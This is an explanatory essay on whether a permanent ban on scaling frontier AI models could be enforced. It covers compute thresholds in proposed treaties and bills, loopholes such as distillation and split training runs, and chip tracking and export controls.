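# Whether a permanent ban on scaling frontier AI models could be enforced, and why other kinds of AI development are harder to police

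## What a scaling ban would forbid, and why it targets computing power

A scaling ban is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute". The cut-off is called a compute threshold. The ban targets frontier models, the general-purpose models that rank among the most capable of their time, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have built them largely by scaling, which means training new models with more compute than earlier ones, usually on more data and with a larger network. Some existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act, already use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models and report on them, but a scaling ban would forbid training above the threshold.

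### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the parts of an artificial neural network affect one another. In pre-training, the long opening stage of training, a computer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights when the network predicts wrongly. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

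A pre-trained model has broad knowledge but makes a poor product. Developers refine it through post-training, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training has usually required far less compute than pre-training, but a lot of human labour. Engineers then build a scaffold around the model, which is ordinary software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps.

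Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. One request uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular product receives an enormous number of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, and the rest to the final training runs that produced models. A limit on the size of a single training run would therefore affect only one of several uses for the same chips.

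Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's operations per second, or FLOP/s, are the car's speed. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a reference chip, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. Ten thousand H100s could finish it in about twelve days at full speed, but it would take rather longer in practice because chips don't reach full speed in a real run.

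Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. The electricity estimate starts from 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100 chips for a little over three months. Each chip can draw 700 watts. Epoch roughly doubles that for switches and other hardware, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and takes three-quarters of the result because average draw is below the peak. xAI's public statements are vague, so these figures could be some way off, but probably not by enough to make such a run easy to hide.

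### Why more compute has made models more capable

The case for limiting compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. For language models, loss measures the error in predicting the next word. The relationship is roughly a power law, L ≈ a·C^(−b), where L is loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the loss by about the same fraction, as long as data and model size grow in step.

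*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument for governing AI through hardware on this pattern. It also draws on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton observed that simple methods with more compute have kept beating methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. Developers have increased compute accordingly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with costs rising 3.5-fold a year.

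Loss and ability are different things, though. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, where an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. They may be right, but someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task also cares whether its answer is exactly right. A compute threshold is therefore a fairly crude way to sort models by likely ability.

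Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but OpenAI's GPT-5 broke that pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing it would have required 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Larger initial training runs still make models better, so capping them would slow progress, but it would restrict only one of several sources of improvement.

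### Why regulators look at chips

AI has three technical ingredients: compute, data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the one a government can practically control. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling. Whoever holds the chips can stop other people from using them, as a last resort by cutting the power. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run.

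The supply chain is also very concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

The physical side of this argument has grown stronger since 2024. The example of an AI supercomputer given by Sastry and colleagues had 20,000 H100s and would draw a little over 25 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre today, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. The biggest sites now need nearly a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as a million American homes, and take about two years to build.

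Code has none of these properties. A paper that describes a better training method is easy to copy, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Data and finished weights spread just as easily once someone has released or stolen them. People's skills are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit a state's control over where people work and what they think about.

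Still, Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which computations it runs, and that some may sit underground or inside other industrial sites. Most of the world's AI hardware is not used for frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta perhaps another 15%. Much of the rest serves cloud customers and recommender systems. An inspector who finds a hall full of chips therefore knows only that a forbidden run could happen there.

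### The 2023 debate on pausing AI

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Thousands of people signed it. Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the idea. The blog post *Pause For Thought* summarises the debate.

All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant. None defended the simple six-month pause that the letter proposed. Some wanted to delay the pause until just before dangerous systems arrive. David Manheim wanted an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and thought development could wait until it existed. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, while Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire, partly because training hardware keeps getting cheaper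 and smaller.

There was more agreement on what a successful pause would have to cover. Governments would ban models above some size, for example those trained with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4. They would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause. Smaller models and new uses of models would remain legal, perhaps under lighter regulation.

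Most participants also accepted that a pause would have to end. If training methods and hardware both keep improving, someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous model on a laptop, and few governments would be willing to police laptops. The post's author tried drastic limits on compute in a forecasting tool and could delay the arrival of transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry, that a supposedly temporary ban might persist, as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests did.

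### Pauses, indefinite bans and permanent bans

A pause ends on a set date. An indefinite ban can be lifted once certain conditions are met, such as an expert consensus that developers know how to keep advanced systems under control. A permanent ban has neither an end date nor conditions for lifting it.

Most serious proposals are for a pause or an indefinite ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that most are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions would also mean giving up AI's benefits. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, extendable by two years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Finke cites Anthony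 Aguirre for the permanent position, that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability.

International law allows a treaty without an exit. Finke explains that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it. The UN Charter, for example, has no termination clause. But governments tend to want a way out. The 1972 missile defence treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had unlimited duration but allowed withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

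So the permanent ban is mainly interesting as a test of how long enforcement can last, and the falling cost of computing power alone makes that test hard. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for ten years, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much compute, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost around $9 million, before any improvement in algorithms. Far more organisations could then afford to break a limit fixed in FLOP. The trend may not hold, and a ban might itself slow it by shrinking the market for AI chips.

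### What "enforceable" can mean

People who argue over whether a scaling ban is enforceable often use different tests. They may be asking whether anyone would detect a violation, whether anyone could stop it once detected, or whether the ban would deter most of those with a reason to break it.

A ban can pass one of these tests and fail another. Satellites might reveal an undeclared data centre in a nuclear-armed state, but other governments might be unwilling to act. Finke assumes a similar situation, in which the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips and the main penalty for cheating is a bad reputation. A large public company, by contrast, might obey for fear of prosecution even if inspectors would catch only one offender in three.

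Stopping a violation also takes time, and the time available may shrink as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models rival countries that agree to pause and then watch each other. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier and the less time its rival has to respond. In one worked example, the agreement is sustainable only through month 18.9. That number depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is general.

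*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the FLOP threshold at which a given policy stops being effective. If dangerous capabilities start to need less compute, regulators have to lower the threshold, more actors can cross it, and the policy may reach its breaking point.

The amount of deterrence a ban needs depends on its purpose. Compliance by most companies may be enough to slow the industry down, but one determined violator defeats a ban meant to stop any single model from causing a catastrophe. Even a ban that nobody breaks could disappoint its supporters if dangerous capabilities can be developed without a large training run.

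### What a ban on scaling leaves alone

Finke is blunt about those other routes: a cap on training compute will not pause AI development, because better data and better algorithms will go on improving models beneath it. For this reason some proposals add further rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would also restrict research into general-purpose capabilities and into methods for spreading one training run across many sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check such research limits, under which companies could still serve their existing models. A ban on scaling alone, without these additions, would leave people free to:

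- invent training methods that get more capability out of the permitted compute, and gather better data;
- fine-tune existing models or train them further with reinforcement learning, unless the law counts that compute towards the limit;
- train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation;
- let a model reason for longer before it answers;
- connect a model to search engines, code and other tools, or run many copies of it as a team;
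- sell access to existing models through an API, a channel by which other people's software sends requests without receiving the weights;
- publish, copy and run the weights of any model that developers trained before the ban or below the line;
- build small specialised models, including some for military use.

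## Where the legal line is drawn: compute thresholds and their loopholes

To write a scaling ban into law, legislators have to turn "too large" into a number. For language models, the usual estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

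Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by six, gives an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer can make this estimate before training begins because it already knows the planned size of the model and the dataset.

Training compute is harder to calculate for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much. American bills usually count "integer or floating-point operations", so developers can't avoid a threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. But an 8-bit operation still counts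 the same as a more precise 16-bit one, and chips do 8-bit operations faster.

### Where the main proposals put the limit

The compute thresholds in proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the lowest limits, and would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would need official approval and monitoring to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but could train below 10^22 FLOP without restriction.

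The drafters chose a low line because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a line set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also expect better algorithms to make a 10^24 model more capable by the time any treaty takes effect. They estimate that some good models are already only a little above the line, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the line allows. So besides freezing the frontier, the treaty would forbid companies to repeat training runs they completed years ago, although they could keep using the resulting models.

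At the other end, *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would both forbid training above 10^27 FLOP. That limit would have allowed Grok 4, whose 246 million H100-hours come to less than 9 × 10^26 FLOP even if the chips ran at full speed. Both proposals also include a limit on FLOP/s, for which Aguirre suggests 10^20, equivalent to 100,000 H100s.

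A limit on computing speed gives inspectors time. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 116 days. Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could in principle finish it in about eight days.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, design a "pause button" for large training runs but are less definite about the compute threshold. They mention 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and 10^20 FLOP/s as the matching figure for a computing cluster. In those proposals, exceeding either figure brings closer scrutiny.

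Current law also requires only scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold that it considers equally capable. The Commission's guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models count as general-purpose.

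California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies above 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue over $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a federal testing programme in a bill reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would also apply above 10^26 operations and would fine developers who don't comply at least $1 million a day.

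The most prominent bill that would stop training is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

| Proposal or law | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Same | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban |
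| Same | 10^24 FLOP of training | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Closer scrutiny |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10^25 operations | Temporary pause, then federal charters |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | Testing, reporting and security duties |
| California's frontier AI act (in force) | 10^26 operations | Transparency and reporting duties |
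| S. 2938 (bill) | 10^26 operations | Federal testing |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, plus a limit on FLOP/s | Ban |

### Why the draft treaty exempts sixteen chips

Inspectors cannot watch every AI chip in the world, so a ban also needs a minimum cluster size below which nobody has to report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets that size at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with more must keep the chips in a monitored facility.

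The 16-chip figure makes sense given how much computing 16 chips can do. Each runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a real training run might achieve half of that, so together they would deliver about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, they would take 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years, to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin.

So the exemption makes it very slow to break the main ban in secret, but it does little to prevent unapproved runs in the monitored tier. The owner of a small cluster could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP every fortnight. The limit on post-training is also weaker than it looks, since 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in just under five months. These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Some developers now train in 8-bit, which is about twice as fast on an H100 and would cut the four years to two.

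A smaller cluster size would require many more university departments and small firms to register their machines. Sixteen looks like a reasonable compromise, as long as people can't easily combine small clusters and 10^24 FLOP remains the right threshold.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's version of the bill (S. 5493) and Casar's (H.R. 10538) are both in committee. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave the proposal little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill still deserves close attention because it combines a temporary limit on compute with a permanent ban on certain capabilities.

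The temporary pause covers "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Products already on sale could apparently stay on sale, but could not be changed. Unless the final text makes an exception, a company that found a dangerous fault in its model could not retrain the model to fix it.

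Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no fixed end date. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a federal charter. Because the pause depends on staffing, a hostile administration or a tight budget could prolong it by leaving posts empty, regardless of the danger.

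The permanent part of the bill would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power and then do so. Neither definition mentions compute, so a developer could break the permanent ban with a model far below 10^25 operations.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. Other people could be banned from the industry for ten years, according to The Standard. The department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

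An earlier summary, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also promised a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forcing a company to dissolve.

### Bans defined by capability or outcome

A legal limit based on capability would target what people are afraid of, and it wouldn't go out of date when someone finds a way to train equally capable models with less compute. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. Even then, the results depend on which tools the testers give the model and how long they spend testing it.

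That makes the crime hard to prevent and to prove. To show that a system outperforms humans "in most domains", a prosecutor would need a list of domains, a way to weight them and a human standard for each. The second definition would be even harder to prove, since nobody can run a test in which a model destroys humanity. The court would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's skill at hacking or biology, and on experts who disagree about what that evidence means.

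Small changes in wording also make a large difference to which systems are banned. The summary that MeriTalk described in early September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, when the sponsors unveiled the bill, the definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* referred to a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The first version would have banned a system that only matched human performance, but the second would allow it unless it also had the power to destroy or disempower humanity.

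The sponsors try to address the timing problem by banning "precursors" too. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six characteristics that could lead to superintelligence and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

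Reason objects that current systems already qualify. The sponsors' own press release stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites the evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether doubling the rate of improvement counts as "greatly" accelerating it. I don't think the word "automate" gives companies any more certainty.

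The ban on possession would reach further, because if an open-weight model had one of the six characteristics, everyone who had downloaded a copy could be breaking the law. The sponsors may be content to outlaw current frontier models, but permanently banning people from owning existing software is a much bigger step than pausing training.

Britain has a bill with a similar aim. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law.

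Legislators can also define a rule by outcome, so that it applies only after harm occurs. California's act does this for incident reports. Its definitions, as published by CounselStack, include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. Harm is far easier to prove than a capability, and such a rule works well enough for accidents from which a society can recover. But it comes too late for the catastrophe that a scaling ban is meant to prevent. The treaty's drafters want to intervene before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to police everyone who runs it.

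### How developers could stay under the limit

Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a company wants to use 1.8 × 10^25. It could stop at 9 × 10^24, declare the model finished, and start a second run from the same weights. If the limit applies to each run separately, both runs are legal. Lawmakers can close this loophole by applying the limit to all the compute used in a model's history. California's act counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

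Compute is harder to count when the older model belongs to someone else, because a company that starts from a downloaded model may not know how much compute went into it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, examines this case along with fine-tuning, heavier use of compute at inference, and "model expansion", in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it. All of these can save training compute while keeping or improving a model's abilities.

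Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

The one-third threshold is sensible for a law about paperwork, because it spares thousands of small firms that fine-tune models for their own use, but it would be a poor rule for a ban. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP modifying Llama without crossing the threshold, which is twelve times what the draft treaty allows for an entire training run. And if regulators compared each modification only with the previous model, three companies in a row could multiply the total compute by almost 2.4 without any of them exceeding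 a third.

A ban could instead set a fixed compute allowance, as the draft treaty does by limiting post-training to 10^23 FLOP, however large the original model was. The Sanders–Casar pause is simpler because it forbids all fine-tuning of covered systems, however little compute it uses. But enforcing either rule depends on detecting quite small amounts of computing.

Distillation is probably the hardest case. A developer could have Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of text, then train a new model with 8 billion parameters on them. Generating the text requires only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model takes another 5 × 10^22. The total is under 10^24, so the new model would fall outside even the draft treaty's ban on large training runs, although training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the limit.

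The EU already counts the compute that developers use to generate synthetic data (training data written by a model), but as the example shows, that isn't enough to catch the student. Regulators could also count the teacher's own training compute, but the web now contains so much text written by large models that this would add to the total for almost any new model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. At $2.50 per H100-hour and half of full speed, the example above would cost about $1.2 million, well below that threshold.

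### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Even if compute were counted perfectly, a threshold might catch the wrong models. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small Llama took about 7 × 10^23, so the draft treaty would have banned Falcon but allowed the better model.

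Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), would rather regulate the companies that develop frontier AI than individual models. They suggest annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. This avoids many of the counting problems, because a company can't avoid regulation by splitting a training run in two. But a spending trigger suits rules about safety practices and disclosure better than a ban, because a company's budget doesn't show which training run it must not start.

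Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the measure is crude. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it a pragmatic and indirect proxy, and prefer it to tests of dangerous capabilities because such tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They also value thresholds because they allow action before a model exists.

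This is a good defence of the EU's threshold, under which a harmless developer caught by mistake only has to do some paperwork, and officials can still add a dangerous model that the filter missed. It is a weaker defence of a ban. If crossing the line is itself the offence, harmless models above it are illegal without any closer look. The draft treaty's monitored tier is a partial remedy, since it lets inspectors look at smaller runs before anything goes wrong. Supporters of a ban can also reply that losing some harmless models is acceptable. Whether it is depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, which can't be determined by counting FLOP.

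A fixed threshold would also need regular revision as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel track a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. The panel would then have to revise the rest of the system too. If it lowered the draft treaty's ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could break it in five months. To restore the four-year margin, governments would have to start monitoring anyone who owned more than one chip.

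## Tracking chips from the factory to the data centre

None of these limits can work unless governments know who has the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, so there are few places to start counting. Secret data centres are getting harder to find because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors would record each chip at a starting point, such as the factory, and track it from there.

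### From lithography to disposal

| Stage | Who does it | What a regulator could control or record |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, for the most advanced machines | Sales, spare parts and servicing |
| Fabrication | Mainly TSMC | Whose designs the factory makes, and how many |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | How much memory each customer buys |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | The number and identity of finished chips |
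| Server assembly | Super Micro and its competitors | Which chips go into which server |
| Sale and resale | Chip designers, distributors, brokers | The buyer's identity, and permission to resell |
| Installation | Data centre operators | Location, cluster size and power supply |
| Disposal | Operators and recyclers | Destruction in front of a witness |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. In *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony in favour of tighter export controls, Feith (2026) argues that American and Dutch cooperation on EUV since 2019 has helped to keep Chinese chipmakers behind the frontier. Controls on other equipment are less effective. Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China many of the tools it needs, and American firms have broken the rules. The Bureau of Industry and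 Security, which runs US export controls, reports in *News and Updates* (2026) that Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea without a licence in 2021 and 2022. The company paid the maximum penalty, twice the value of the goods, but the settlement did not come until February 2026.

Packaging is probably the best stage to start registering chips, because that is when a factory joins the processor to its memory and the chip becomes usable. Inspectors could also check the factory's declared output against its memory purchases. Each Nvidia H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a factory that declared 100,000 H200s but bought a million stacks would have to account for the other 400,000.

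US rules already apply at these stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on some high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Factories and packaging firms also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US government recognises the designer, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

### What a registry would record

A registry would have to record each chip's serial number, model, speed, owner, building and cluster, and every later sale, repair or move. Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement on AI, includes much of this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, it would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and owners to get permission before reselling chips. Someone would also have to watch old chips being destroyed, or chips reported as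 scrapped could end up in an undeclared cluster.

Inspectors could start with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

In November 2025 an Nvidia spokesman said the company's controls tracked all sales of its AI chips, including second-hand ones, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing its chips into China. He said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A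 registry would have to track chips at least as far as these later buyers.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in southern Malaysia and not in Shenzhen, because a reply over fibre from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

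Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location, for example by having a computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China. Owners can also disconnect a chip. The registry would then show that it was missing but not where it had gone, so a treaty would have to allow inspections when a chip stops responding for a long time.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, so it could cover some chips already in use. The Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to add tracking measures, has support from both parties but is still before Congress. Nvidia plans to require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Nvidia would be reporting on its own customers, so a treaty couldn't rely on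 the tool unless inspectors could check it independently.

### Production caps and halts

Governments could also limit how many AI chips factories make, or stop production altogether. Feith cites an estimate that US production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is over 23 million H100s by the performance measure in US export rules, which counts a B300 as about 3.4 H100s. A one-year halt would avoid the need to track a similar number of chips.

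But a halt does nothing about chips that people already own, which last for several years. It would also affect every use of AI chips, including running existing models for customers, to stop a few forbidden training runs. A cap is less disruptive, and it also helps with verification because it limits how many chips a cheating factory could pass off as normal output.

Production of ordinary computers might eventually need a cap too. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to link together in secret. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to double from its current level, Plan A suggests considering tradable production quotas or redesigning chips so they can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects that point to come in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. It would come sooner under a limit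 of 10^24 FLOP, which is far below frontier scale.

### What US export rules require

No government has yet tried to register every AI chip. The closest test is the US effort, since October 2022, to keep the best ones out of China.

The rules now allow some sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, and began to consider applications case by case. The text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among other things, an exporter must show that:

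- sales of the product to China and Macau, measured by total performance, are no more than half of its US sales;
- the buyer screens its own customers to keep out military and other prohibited users, including those who would connect remotely;
- the government has a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran;
- any cloud company using the chips won't pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed customers without permission;
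- an independent American laboratory has checked every shipment before it leaves the country.

The laboratory can choose a representative sample to test instead of testing every chip. It measures speed, memory and connections to other chips. It must have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. A chip registry would need similar testing, because recording a fast chip as a slow one would hide computing power, but the test can't show where the chip will be a month later.

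Another rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers renting chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 H100s. The exporter must obtain the data centre's own customer checks, and if the data centre doesn't provide enough information, officials presume that the exporter knew. Splitting the chips between linked sites doesn't avoid the rule. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also generally need a licence, with an exception for some US-related companies.

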